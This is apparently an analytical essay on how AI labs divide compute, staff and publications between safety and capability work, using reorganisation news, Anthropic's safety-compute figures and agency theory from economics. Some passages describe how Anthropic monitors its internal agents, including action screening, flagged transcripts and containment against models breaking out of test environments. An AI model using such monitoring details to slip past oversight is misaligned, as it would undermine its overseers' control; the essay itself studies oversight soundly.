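The Preparedness case is currently good evidence of a reorganisation but weak evidence of diversion. A list of who assessed catastrophic risks in June and in September, and how they spent their time, would resolve most of the uncertainty about diversion.

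### Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic

Larger companies had closed similar teams before OpenAI did. Microsoft's ethics and society team helped designers and engineers apply the company's responsible AI principles to products. The team shrank from a peak of about 30 people in 2020 to about seven after a reorganisation in October 2022, and Microsoft laid off those who remained in March 2023. The company kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets rules and principles, and said it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI there and in its product teams.

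Microsoft's claim of growth elsewhere may well be true, but it does not show that the same work continued. An office that writes rules has little effect on a product if nobody helps the product's designers follow them.

Meta split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, moving most of the members to the team developing generative AI products and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said they would continue to support responsible AI work across the company. This was closer to OpenAI's merger than to Microsoft's layoffs, since the staff stayed at the company. The Meta and Microsoft teams dealt mainly with harms such as bias and unfair treatment, so they are only loose precedents for teams that test models for catastrophic risks.

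News reports less often describe companies moving staff towards safety, but Anthropic did something similar in August 2026. It said it had moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, about ten times the number of people Kokotajlo counted as leaving OpenAI's AGI safety work. This is roughly the reverse of the diversion that critics of the labs worry about.

How much of this is safety work depends on what the engineers do:

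- **Security** has the strongest claim. Engineers who stop thieves from stealing a model, or stop the model from breaking out of a test environment, are keeping it from causing harm. Engineers who protect the billing system from fraud are doing something useful that has little to do with AI safety.
- **Reliability** mostly means keeping the service running for customers. That is commercial work, except where it covers the systems that monitor models for misuse.
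- **Privacy** protects people from a real harm, but often the harm comes from the company's handling of their data and not from anything a model does.

If a third of the engineers went to each of the three areas, and half the security work concerned the models, about 25 of the 150 would be doing safety work in a strict sense. These proportions are invented, and the real number could be much higher. Even 25 would be nearly as many as Kokotajlo counted in the whole group at OpenAI before the departures. But if Anthropic counted all 150 as safety staff, most of the increase would come from relabelling. The move also doesn't show how long the engineers will stay, and a few months of emergency repairs would be a smaller commitment than a permanent transfer.

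OpenAI's response to its July incident is harder to classify this way. In its August statement, OpenAI named leaders for three areas of risk but didn't say whether it had hired anyone or given them more staff. That same month, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) cited a Wired report that the teams overseeing alignment for OpenAI's most powerful models were in the middle of a messy reorganisation. The reorganisation would probably slow alignment work for a while, even if OpenAI intended to expand it.

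### Embedded staff or a separate team

In several of these cases, the main question is whether safety researchers should work inside the teams that build models and products or in a team of their own.

The main argument for embedding safety researchers in training teams is that much of a model's behaviour depends on choices made during training. A researcher who works with the training team can still change the data or the way the model is rewarded. Heidecke's job included work on a method that rewards models for following written rules, which would be hard to do from outside the training process. A separate team may see the model only when it is nearly finished, and may then be able to propose only a delay.

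OpenAI made a similar change in 2025 to its Model Behavior team, a group of about 14 researchers who shaped how its models interact with people. TechCrunch reported that Chen moved them into Post Training, the larger group that improves models after their initial training. The researchers may well have become more effective there, since Post Training has a lot of influence on how models behave toward people.

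Embedding safety researchers in training teams could also help them get compute. Being a separate team did not protect Superalignment from the refusals that Kahn's sources described. An executive can easily turn down one identifiable team. Researchers inside a training team can use that team's compute, although its leader will want them to use it to improve the model.

The argument for a separate safety team is mostly about who decides when safety and speed conflict. Suppose a tester wants another month with a model, and her manager is also responsible for finishing it on time. The manager may weigh the two goals fairly, but the rest of his job pushes him towards finishing. If the tester reports to somebody responsible only for safety, that person has a reason to take the disagreement to the chief executive. aidatumpoint makes a version of this point about the July merger, arguing that the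 structure matters more than how many safety leaders have left.

Embedded researchers may also come to think like the people around them. Kokotajlo told Goldman that what counts as a reasonable view at a lab depends on what most people there believe and on their incentives. He was speaking about the whole company, but the pressure to conform is presumably stronger on a team with a launch date. A separate team at least gives safety researchers colleagues who share their concerns.

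Keeping safety researchers in one team makes them easier to count. If a company cuts a safety team from 40 people to 20, somebody will notice. If those 40 people are spread over ten product teams, each team can move two of them to other work, and there may be no record of the change.

These arguments seem to apply to different parts of the job. Embedding makes the most sense for designing safeguards, which requires detailed knowledge of the model. Deciding whether a model is safe enough to release is better suited to a separate team, because the reviewers have to be able to decide against the people who built it. A lab can do both by putting most of its safety researchers in the model teams and keeping a smaller review team with its own budget and direct access to the board.

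OpenAI has part of this arrangement. After closing its Superalignment team in May 2024, it set up a safety and security committee, which became a board committee with authority to delay releases that September. So the July merger did not remove the company's last formal check on a launch. But directors can't test models themselves, so they depend on safety staff to report problems. If those staff report to the head of research, the committee may hear about a problem late or in a milder form.

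### What headlines about closures miss

News coverage can make a reorganisation look like job cuts. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* referred to "staff cuts", although it also said that OpenAI had given the team's work to senior staff in other teams. Constantin, describing the same Financial Times report, wrote that nobody appeared to have lost a job. Someone who read only Engadget's article would probably conclude that OpenAI had fired the people who check for catastrophic risks.

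Closures are also much more likely to make the news than hiring. Suppose a lab closes a safety team of ten people, five of whom leave, and over the next year hires 20 safety researchers into its model teams. It would have 15 more safety researchers than before, but the only public record would be an article about the closure. The lab could publish its hiring numbers, but unless it did so regularly, outsiders would suspect it of choosing a good year.

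Public reports can also understate losses. OpenAI's AGI safety staff fell from 30 to 16 without a team closure, and the public learned the number because one former employee kept count. Similar gradual losses may be happening at labs that have never had negative press coverage. In June 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published a letter saying that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns about risks, as Platformer reported in *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. OpenAI may account for a large number of the reported cases partly because many of its former employees have been willing to talk.

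A list of closures can count the same people several times. Some members of Superalignment moved to other teams at OpenAI where they could work on similar projects, according to Goldman. A researcher who did this in 2024 and then joined Heidecke's organisation would have been through two of the changes in the table's period, including Superalignment's closure, but might have done the same kind of research throughout. To tell whether safety leaders leave unusually often, one would also need to know the turnover among all of OpenAI's senior staff. Gizmodo counts five safety leaders who left between May 2024 and July 2026, but OpenAI also lost its chief revenue officer, its former chief operating officer and its second-in-command in about a month in the summer of 2026, according to Axios.

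## Measured shares of compute, staff and publications

There are very few measurements of the share of compute, staff or publications that AI labs devote to safety. Such measurements would show how large a lab's safety effort is and whether it is growing better than news of closed teams and resignations does. Anthropic has published the share of its compute that went to safety in one week. Outsiders have used much rougher methods to try to count safety staff at OpenAI and safety publications at three labs.

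### Anthropic's 6 percent

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that safety work had used about 6 percent of its AI R&D compute in the week of July 13 to 20. The safety share was about 12 percent for the part of its R&D carried out by AI agents, which are systems that work through tasks of many steps with little supervision. According to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026), safety work included alignment, evaluations and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

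Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Anthropic called both figures conservative because it had counted compute that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work. How much this lowers the safety share depends on how much compute goes to such mixed work. For example, if 6 of every 100 units of R&D compute went to work mainly about safety, 84 to work mainly about capability, and 10 to work that advanced both equally, Anthropic's rule would give a safety share of 6 percent. Splitting the mixed work in half would give 11 percent, and counting all of it as safety would give 16 percent.

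The rule doesn't make 6 percent a strict minimum, though. If Anthropic assigned each project to its main purpose, a project that was 60 percent about safety would have counted in full.

Compute also doesn't measure much of the work people do. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports the company's warning that compute is an imperfect measure of safety investment because some safety research relies more on human expertise. For example, an automated system flags one or two of every 1,000 transcripts of the work of Anthropic's own agents, and about 50 high-priority cases a week go to human reviewers. Those reviewers may be doing some of the most important safety work at Anthropic, but reading 50 transcripts uses almost no compute. Training a frontier model, by contrast, uses an enormous number of chips for each person involved. A lab could therefore give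 safety 6 percent of its R&D compute and a much larger share of its researchers.

Other parts of the same oversight use a lot of compute. Anthropic screens every action before its agents carry it out. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time, and the screening system blocked over 21,000 of their more than one billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. If Anthropic counts the screening as safety work, its recorded safety compute will grow whenever it runs more agents, even if researchers get no more compute for experiments. Press accounts don't make clear whether it does. Infobae lists only kinds of research, whereas Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, describes the whole safety share as "safety monitoring".

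A week is also a short sample for a company that does large training runs. If a lab uses 100 units of compute for R&D, including 50 for one large run and 6 for safety, its safety share is 6 percent. If the run ends and the lab moves those 50 units to serving customers, the share rises to 12 percent, although the safety researchers still have 6 units. An outsider would need to know what Anthropic was training from July 13 to 20 to judge whether that week was typical.

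### What the 12 percent means

Journalists disagree about what the second figure measures. Soni, Infobae and Business Today report that 12 percent of the compute for AI-driven R&D went to safety. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* instead reports that AI-driven R&D accounted for 12 percent of all R&D compute, which would make the figure a measure of automation rather than safety. The first reading is much more likely, since three outlets give it and Ghaffary also treats the number as a safety share.

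On the first reading, the two figures together imply that AI agents directed at most about half of Anthropic's R&D compute. If they had directed more, their safety work alone would have exceeded 6 percent of the total. If they directed 30 percent, their safety work would account for 3.6 percent of all R&D compute. The remaining 2.4 percentage points would come from the 70 percent that people directed, so only 3.4 percent of the compute people directed would have gone to safety.

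The gap between the agents and their human colleagues could have explanations other than the agents caring more about safety. People probably still direct the largest training runs, which would lower the safety share of human-directed work. Safety research may also be easier to hand to agents than other work, for example because it involves running many small tests. But the gap does suggest that the overall safety share could rise as Anthropic automates more of its research, even if nobody decides to give safety a higher priority.

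### Shares of different totals

Anthropic's 6 percent is a share of R&D compute, which excludes the chips that serve customers. Tom's Hardware estimated that serving customers took at most 27 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, leaving at least 73 percent for everything else. If R&D used exactly 73 percent of all compute, the 6 percent would be about 4.4 percent of the total. This figure is only illustrative, because it combines one week's share with six months of spending and assumes that every dollar buys the same amount of compute.

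The same share of R&D compute would be a smaller share of total compute at a lab that used more of its chips to serve customers. Based on Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI spent about 55 percent of its compute budget on R&D in 2025, so 6 percent of its R&D compute would be 3.3 percent of the total. The 1 to 2 percent reported for OpenAI's Superalignment team is even harder to compare with Anthropic's figure, because it covers one team and the total is unknown.

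Some press coverage did not make clear which total the safety percentages were shares of. Ghaffary, writing for Bloomberg, reported that 6 to 12 percent of Anthropic's computing resources went to safety, depending on the type of research. A reader could easily take this as a share of the company's total compute. If R&D is 73 percent of total compute, 12 percent of the total would be over 16 percent of R&D compute, nearly three times the share Anthropic reported.

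A falling share can also obscure growth in spending. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expenses were $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. Subtracting the $2.38 billion it spent on serving customers leaves about $6.6 billion, and 6 percent of that is around $390 million. The same subtraction for the first half of 2025 leaves about $1.3 billion. Safety's share then is not publicly known, but if it was 12 percent, safety work had about $156 million of compute. In that case, safety's share would have been heavily diluted, halving in a year while its spending rose to two and a half times the earlier amount. A critic could accurately cite the fall in share, and a company spokesperson could accurately cite the rise in spending.

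### What Anthropic tells investors

The S-1 that Anthropic filed publicly on October 26, 2026 doesn't establish how much the company spends on safety. It doesn't break down compute by workload, so investors can't calculate safety's share of the $8.945 billion.

Anthropic told investors in the earlier draft that safety research competes for compute, money and researchers. Money looks like the least scarce of the three. Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June, according to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. It has also promised much of its future money to suppliers. IBTimes UK cites a Reuters report that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion on infrastructure over a decade, about 80 percent of it non-cancellable or payable whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity. Still, a safety team at Anthropic that lacks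 something it needs is probably short of chips or experienced people, which a bigger budget would provide only slowly.

thezvi argues that Anthropic downplays in the S-1 both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay real costs for safety. This would make sense for a company that is selling shares, because some investors dislike spending that brings in no revenue. It also means that a safety budget in an S-1 would need careful reading. Anthropic could please those investors by defining safety narrowly and reporting a small number.

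*Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic published the September post days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to coordinate on slowing down, and that the post described how Anthropic made the measurements so that other labs could copy them. A company in that position would want its safety share to look high, but Anthropic chose a counting rule that lowered the number and published 6 percent, which many readers would consider small. This is some reason to believe the figure, though a weaker one than an outside check.

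### Other labs and staff counts

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to have published a comparable figure for the share of their compute used for safety. OpenAI pledged 20 percent, but Altman gave no figure for actual use when he restated the pledge in 2024. Without a figure from a second lab, there is no way to tell whether 6 percent is high or low for the industry.

Reliable counts of safety staff are also rare. The best-known count, Daniel Kokotajlo's of OpenAI's AGI safety staff, depends on his own judgment of who belonged in the group, and another former employee might include different people.

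Staff shares, like compute shares, depend on which total is used. By Kokotajlo's count, 16 AGI safety staff remained at OpenAI, about 0.9 percent of its employees, but those employees included salespeople, lawyers and recruiters. If a quarter of the company did research, the AGI safety staff were 3.8 percent of the researchers. Hiring a large sales force lowers a lab's safety share of all staff but has little bearing on whether safety researchers are losing out to capability researchers.

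Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to thezvi, but the number of safety staff is not known. The 150 product engineers it moved to security, reliability and privacy in August were nearly 3 percent of that total. The move came after the July sample week, so a second measurement of compute might show whether the engineers' new work also received more chips.

### What labs publish

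Outsiders can see labs' publications, so it is tempting to use them in place of internal records. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), a study on a personal website, covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog between 2016 and 2025, 86 from Anthropic's between 2021 and 2025, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. The author, who thinks the safety share should be very high, gave each title to one of Google's Gemini models, which estimated the probability that the publication was about safety, capabilities or something else. The author then rounded the safety probability to a yes or no and fitted a curve for each company to show how the chance that a publication was about safety changed over time.

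Anthropic's safety share fell steadily, a trend the author called "very robust", while OpenAI's rose and Google DeepMind's seemed to rise slightly. The author concluded that Anthropic owes its reputation as the safety company mostly to its work around 2023, and that someone who looked only at recent output might rank it equal with OpenAI.

The method gives no credit to a title with a 45 percent chance of being about safety, even if safety is the most likely of the three topics. Ten such titles would add nothing to a lab's safety count, although by the model's estimates four or five of them were probably about safety. The yearly counts are also small. OpenAI's 59 posts average about six a year, so in a typical year one more or one fewer post on safety changes its share by about 17 percentage points.

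The study also counts a short policy post the same as a paper that took ten researchers a year, which the author considers its biggest fault. Google DeepMind's index lists research papers in general, while the other two companies choose what to feature on their blogs. The author therefore thinks Google DeepMind's share better reflects how its researchers divide their time. Using preprints (papers that researchers post online before peer review) would make the comparison fairer and allow it to include more companies.

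Anthropic's safety share may well have fallen because the company published more on other topics. The author suggests that the people who work on capabilities and products, such as the coding tool Claude Code, may have become more vocal. If a hypothetical company publishes ten posts one year, eight of them on safety, and 30 a few years later, 15 of them on safety, its safety share drops from 80 to 50 percent while its safety output nearly doubles. A company that grew from a small research lab into a large business in five years could easily have a pattern like this.

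A more serious objection is that labs publish little of their main capability work. Training details for a lab's best model are valuable to competitors, whereas most safety findings can be shared with little competitive harm and may improve the lab's reputation. Safety is therefore likely to make up a larger share of a lab's publications than of its work. Growing secrecy can also raise the safety share of publications. A lab that publishes 20 capability papers and ten safety papers a year has a safety share of one third. If it starts keeping half of the capability papers secret, the share rises to one half, even if its research has not changed. OpenAI's improvement could be partly due to growing secrecy.

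Labs can also withhold safety research from publication. The author reports, based on conversations with some safety researchers at Google DeepMind, that researchers there seem to find it harder to get resources or permission to publish. Kokotajlo and Miles Brundage complained about limits on publishing at OpenAI. When a lab blocks a safety paper, safety's share of its publications falls even though the research was done. The Google DeepMind researchers may be describing a real shortage of resources, but the report is second-hand, its sources are unnamed, and publication counts can't confirm it.

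Publication trends are therefore weak evidence of how labs divide compute or staff. They are better evidence of what a lab wants the public to see, and Anthropic seems to be showing more of its commercial side than it used to.

### Why safety and capability research are hard to separate

Anthropic's compute figure and the publication study both rely on a person or a model to identify which work is about safety. Plenty of work is easy to classify. Speeding up a training run is capability research, and testing whether a model lies to its supervisors is safety research. A lot of the work in between is harder to classify because it advances both capabilities and safety.

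Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it less likely to do something harmful that nobody asked for, and also makes it easier to sell. A test of whether a model can break into computer systems helps a safety team decide if the lab can release it, and helps the capability team see whether its latest training method has improved the model's programming. Interpretability researchers who find out why a model makes a certain error may have found a way to detect deception, improve the model's reasoning, or both, and they often won't know which until they have used the compute.

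One could classify work by the researchers' intentions, its results or the team that did it. Intentions are easy to record in advance but also easy to exaggerate. Results matter most but may take years to become clear. Classifying by team is simple, but a reorganisation like OpenAI's merger of safety into research could immediately change the measured share.

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues compared many models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capabilities, and found that the two were highly correlated for many of the benchmarks. A lab could therefore report progress on safety when it had only built a better model. The finding also matters for measuring resources, because if a safety benchmark improves automatically as models get more capable, compute spent on raising its score might have been no different from compute spent on capabilities.

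The work can still be useful, because a property that usually improves with capability may fail to do so in a particular model, and someone has to check. But this overlap gives a lab a lot of freedom in what it reports. Anthropic counted evenly balanced work as capability. Another lab could count it as safety, publish 16 percent instead of 6, and defend the choice honestly.

Automated classification is faster but not necessarily more consistent. A language model applies the same instructions to thousands of projects, which is an advantage over asking each team to label its own work. But if a lab switches to a newer model, the measured safety share may change because the new model classifies borderline projects differently. According to Business Today, Anthropic acknowledged that there are no standard methods for measurements like these and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-produced work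 is risky.

### What a trend would require

Soni reports that Anthropic intends to publish its new measurements regularly, so a second safety share may come out before long. Whether the two are comparable will depend mostly on the definitions. If Anthropic changes its counting rule or classifier, it could apply the new version to the July data too and publish both results. It would also help if Anthropic reported the amount of compute alongside the share, showed the evenly balanced work as its own category, and sampled several weeks.

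Someone outside the company would then have to check the numbers. Anthropic plans to bring in third-party evaluators from several organisations, give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, and have them monitor key metrics, including the ones in the September post. Anthropic also argues, in a passage that Wheatley quotes, that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. This is true of total compute, since chips are physical objects and cloud providers send bills for them. An evaluator with access to internal records could also check the share used for safety, but would have to go through individual projects, which would be slow.

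Checking the share would matter more if it became a target. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic gave reserving resources for safety work as one example of how compute measurements could be used. A lab that had to reserve, say, 10 percent of its R&D compute for safety would have a strong incentive to relabel other projects as safety work to reach that figure. Anthropic also expects its figures to shift if labs coordinate on slowing down, so a trend measured from July 2026 might soon need a new baseline.

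Measuring compute alone would still leave out the work people do. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) proposes metrics for tracking how far AI has taken over AI research. They are meant partly to show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety, which existing data (mostly capability benchmarks) may not reveal. One metric is the capital share of R&D spending, roughly the part that pays for things like compute instead of people.

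Safety's share of a lab's R&D budget depends partly on the capital share, the fraction of the budget spent on compute. If a lab spends 80 percent of its R&D budget on compute and 20 percent on staff, and safety gets 6 percent of the compute spending and 15 percent of the staff spending, safety gets 7.8 percent of the whole budget. If automation then raises the capital share to 95 percent, safety gets only about 6.5 percent of the budget, even though its shares of compute and staff spending are the same as before. An outsider who saw only the budget figure might suspect diversion, but the drop would not show up in safety's share of compute.

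Labs are mostly free to decide whether to release these figures. *When AI Builds AI*, by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, reports that information about the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies, although some early transparency laws exist. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents, and New York's RAISE Act imposes broadly similar duties. A safety framework explains how a lab assesses and limits catastrophic risks, but a lab can describe its tests in detail without stating how many people run them or how much compute they get.

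## Theory of managers' incentives

Labs publish too little to show why safety work gets the share of compute and staff it does. Economists have long studied why managers use a company's resources in ways its owners would not choose, and two of their explanations could apply to safety work. Managers may neglect work whose results the owners can't see, or they may engage in empire building, which means growing an organisation, or a part of it, beyond what serves its owners. The first explanation gives a better reason to expect safety work to lose resources, because empire building could also help it.

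### The agency problem

A company's shareholders can't run it themselves, so they hire managers to do it. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, call this an agency relationship, with shareholders as principals and managers as their agents. If both sides look after their own interests, managers will sometimes make decisions that shareholders would not have made. According to *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen* (2025), Jensen's central idea was that people pursue their own objectives, and that the resulting conflicts impose costs that organisations have to manage.

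Jensen and Meckling divide agency costs into monitoring, bonding and residual loss. Monitoring is what shareholders spend to control managers, by watching them or by setting budgets and pay. Bonding is what managers spend to guarantee their own good behaviour. Residual loss is the value that shareholders still lose because perfect control would be too expensive. A lab's board might monitor its chief executive by demanding a quarterly report on safety compute, and he might bond himself by hiring an outside auditor to confirm that he had kept a pledge about it. If he still moved some chips to a product launch against the shareholders' wishes, the value the shareholders lost would be residual loss.

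Their simplest example is an owner who sells part of his company and keeps running it. While he owns all the shares, spending a dollar of the company's money on a lavish office costs him a dollar. Once he owns only 95 percent, it costs him 95 cents, so he spends a little more. Investors expect this and pay less for the shares, so the seller bears the expected loss and has a reason to accept some monitoring. By the same logic, a founder who could guarantee that safety work would keep its compute might get a better price for his shares, but only from investors who valued that work.

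Jensen and Meckling thought the most important conflict probably concerns effort rather than perks, because a manager with a smaller stake has less reason to take on demanding work such as looking for new ventures or learning about new technology. Safety work can also be demanding for a manager. After a worrying test result, a manager may have to delay a launch and defend the delay to colleagues, and can avoid this by running fewer tests.

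The agency problem exists at every level, since a chief executive depends on vice-presidents he can't fully control, and they depend on team leaders. According to Kahn's sources, OpenAI's vice-president of research told the Superalignment team that its requests for compute had been refused. A vice-president in that position might be carrying out the chief executive's wishes or protecting a target of his own, and an outsider can't tell which from the refusal alone.

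### Pay for results that owners can measure

Owners often try to solve the agency problem by paying managers for results. This can backfire when owners can measure only some parts of the job. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the example of paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect this to make teachers work harder, while critics expect teachers to neglect things the tests don't measure, such as encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

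In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an agent divides his attention among several tasks. The employer sees only an imperfect measure of what his attention produces, and some tasks may have no measure. She pays him a fixed wage plus an amount for each unit of measured performance.

Suppose there are two tasks and she can measure only one. If the agent doesn't mind risk, the best rate for the measured task is

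B₁ − kB₂

where B₁ and B₂ are the value to the employer of a little more attention to the measured and unmeasured tasks, and k is how much attention the unmeasured task loses when the measured one gains a unit. If B₁ is 2, B₂ is 1 and k is one half, the best rate is 1.5. The employer should pay less than the measured work is worth to her, because some of the extra attention she buys comes out of work she can't see. The best rate is lower still if the agent dislikes risk and the measure is noisy. If k is large enough, it can be zero or even negative.

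The number k is negative when doing one task makes the other easier. An engineer who knows a model's training code may find it easier to test the model for dangerous behaviour, so paying her for capability research could lead her to do more testing. But a manager who divides a fixed amount of compute can't benefit from this, because any compute given to capability research is unavailable for safety work.

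An example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a manager at a lab splits 100 units of compute, giving *a* units to capability research and *s* units to safety work. The results of each grow with the square root of its compute, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. The manager chooses the split that maximises

b₁√a + b₂√s

where b₁ and b₂ are the weights on capability results and safety results. Moving one more unit from safety to capability gains roughly b₁/(2√a) and loses roughly b₂/(2√s). At the best split the two are equal, which gives

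a/s = (b₁/b₂)²

If the owners give capability results twice the weight of safety results, they want a/s to be 4, with 80 units of compute going to capability research and 20 to safety work. They build the same weights into the manager's bonus but see only half of the safety results, perhaps because the other half consists of accidents that never happened. The bonus in effect weights capability over safety by 4 to 1 instead of 2 to 1, so the manager sets a/s to 16 and gives safety work only about 6 units, 70 percent less than the owners wanted.

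The outcome depends heavily on how much of the safety results the owners can see. If they saw three quarters, safety would get about 12 units, and if they saw a quarter, it would get 1.5. If safety work already had 20 units when the owners introduced the bonus, the manager would divert 14 of them. If the bonus had always existed, nobody would see a cut.

The owners might not notice much either. By their own weights, the total value of the lab's results falls from 22.4 to 21.8, or about 2.4 percent, because better capability results nearly make up for the lost safety results. The small loss depends on the assumption that one kind of result can replace the other. If the owners' value is instead a^0.8 × s^0.2, which also makes 80 and 20 the best split but is zero without safety work, the same shift reduces it by about 11 percent.

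### Alternatives to a bonus

Holmstrom and Milgrom show that if a job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best contract has no bonus. They assume that people will do some work for a fixed wage and, within limits, don't mind how they divide it between tasks, so they divide it as the employer wishes. Under that assumption, flat pay would restore the 80/20 split at the invented lab. But it might make the manager less diligent. If he used the compute so carelessly that 100 units achieved what 90 had before, the value to the owners would be 21.2, less than under the flawed bonus. With these weights, flat pay is better only if the manager wastes less than about 5 percent of the compute.

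The owners could instead pay double for the safety results they see. This works in the example because they always see half of the results. In reality, the manager could choose safety projects with visible results and drop the rest. For instance, he might try to raise scores on the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues found to be highly correlated with general capability.

Rules can partly substitute for incentive pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that employers should restrict workers' activities most tightly where good performance is hard to measure and reward. They assume that banning an activity is easier than limiting it, and give the example of personal phone calls, which many offices forbid but would struggle to limit to 2 percent of working hours. A lab could forbid product teams from using the safety team's chips. This would be easier to enforce than a rule that let them borrow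 the chips in an emergency, because the people responsible for a launch can regard any launch as an emergency.

Another option is to divide the work by how easy it is to measure. In the model, an employer with two identical workers should give one the easiest tasks to measure and strong incentives, and the other the hardest tasks to measure and weaker incentives. This is an argument for a separate safety team. It is also a reason for concern about OpenAI's merger of safety into research, which made one executive responsible for both, although the effect would depend on what OpenAI rewards her for.

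Holmstrom and Milgrom admit that their model exaggerates how freely an employer can separate tasks. A factory worker can always go faster by taking less care, so an employer cannot make one person responsible for speed and another for quality. Safety work done during training may be just as hard to separate from capability research.

Owners can also change what the manager owns. Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss fast-food chains, where franchisees paid the chain at most 10 percent of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically got no bonus for sales or profit. A franchisee who lets his restaurant's reputation decline loses money in later years, so a strong incentive to sell does less damage. A lab might try to do the same by paying its managers in shares, whose value depends on the company's long-term future as well as this year's results.

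### Short-term pressure from the share price

Giving managers shares doesn't fully solve the problem, because investors also have to judge a company by what they can see. *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein 1989) models managers who own shares and care partly about today's price. Investors use current earnings to forecast future earnings, so a manager can raise the price by cutting investments that investors can't distinguish from ordinary running costs.

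Investors in the model know that managers inflate earnings, and they discount the figures accordingly. A manager who stopped would still face the discount, so his company would look weaker than it was. Everyone would be better off if managers invested properly and investors believed the figures, but then each manager would have a reason to inflate earnings.

The size of the distortion depends on the return that a hidden investment must promise before a manager will make it. If this required return is h, Stein's result can be written as

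1 + h = [(1 + r)/(1 − π)] × [1 + πα/r]

Here r is the return that investors require, π is the fraction of his shares that the manager expects to sell at today's price, and α measures how strongly current earnings affect forecasts. If he expects to sell none, h equals r and there is no distortion. If r is 10 percent, π is 0.1 and α is 0.2 (invented values), h is about 47 percent. This manager would reject a hidden investment returning 40 percent, even though his investors require only 10 percent.

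Safety research could be an investment of this kind. If a lab reports a single figure for all its research, outsiders can't see a cut to safety work, but they can see the revenue from customers who use the freed chips. Stein expects managers to be least likely to cut spending that accounts show clearly, such as the cost of a new factory. Publishing a safety budget might therefore protect it if investors thought safety work would increase future profits. If they thought most of the benefit went to the public, they might welcome a cut.

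The pressure is stronger in companies that will soon have to issue new shares, so we might expect more of it at labs that keep raising money. It is weaker in start-ups whose future depends on products that don't exist yet, because investors can learn little about those products from current earnings. Labs have some features of both. Investors may also care more about growth than about earnings. Aghion and Stein (2008) treat a company's choice between growth and profit margins as a multitask problem like those Holmstrom and Milgrom studied, and consider how investors' emphasis can change over time. A lab whose investors wanted growth might move safety researchers' chips to serving customers instead of trying to save money.

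Stein also describes how this pressure could lead managers to move money between parts of one company. If a biotechnology unit joins a mature business, managers may divert the unit's research funds to improve the earnings that investors use to judge the mature business. A long-term safety team inside a lab with a large customer business could be vulnerable in the same way.

His suggestive example is Analog Devices, a chip maker that set up a subsidiary in 1980 to finance small technology firms. Accounting rules kept those firms' losses out of Analog's reported earnings until the rules changed in 1985. The subsidiary's investments fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, while Analog's in-house research kept growing. This fits the idea that managers cut the investments because they had started to hurt reported earnings, but Analog is only one company, and the investments may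 have become less attractive for other reasons.

### Empire building and free cash flow

Jensen, unlike Stein, saw pressure from investors mainly as a useful discipline and worried more about managers who had too much money. *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (Jensen, 1986) defines free cash flow as the cash left after a company has funded every project worth more than it costs. Shareholders want this money paid out to them, but managers have reasons to keep it and expand the company.

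Growth gives a company's managers power over more resources, and their pay tends to rise with sales. Companies also often reward middle managers with promotions instead of annual bonuses, and growth creates the posts these promotions require. A manager can therefore benefit from an expansion that loses money for shareholders.

Jensen's main example is the oil industry after the price increases of the 1970s. Oil companies had plenty of cash but needed to shrink, because demand had fallen and they had too much capacity. They kept spending heavily on exploration even though the average return was less than the cost of capital. They also bought businesses they knew little about. Mobil acquired a retailer, and Exxon acquired an office equipment maker. Jensen argued that debt can prevent such waste, because managers who miss debt payments risk bankrupting the company.

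AI labs don't currently fit this account well. Jensen himself wrote that debt matters less as a control on fast-growing companies with many profitable projects and no free cash flow, because they regularly have to raise money from investors, who scrutinize them. *Agency Cost of Free Cash Flow, Capital Allocation, and Payouts* notes that companies at the later stage of life when they distribute cash to shareholders dominate the public stock markets by value and earnings. A lab that is still raising tens of billions of dollars is at an earlier stage.

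A lab with a large bank balance may still have no free cash flow in Jensen's sense. Anthropic, for example, may need all of its cash for profitable projects and its commitments to suppliers. But once a lab has raised enough money for several years, its managers can spend it without persuading investors each time, so the discipline Jensen describes would be weaker until the next round of fundraising.

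### How headquarters divides resources

Empire building can also happen inside a company, where the heads of different units compete for money, staff or compute. Economists call the way headquarters divides these resources an internal capital market, and they disagree about how well it works.

The optimistic view is that headquarters can move resources to where they are most useful. Stein (1997), in *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources*, calls this "winner-picking". Headquarters controls its units, so it can take money from one and give it to another when their prospects change, which a bank lending to two separate companies can't do. This may create value even if the company as a whole can't raise more money.

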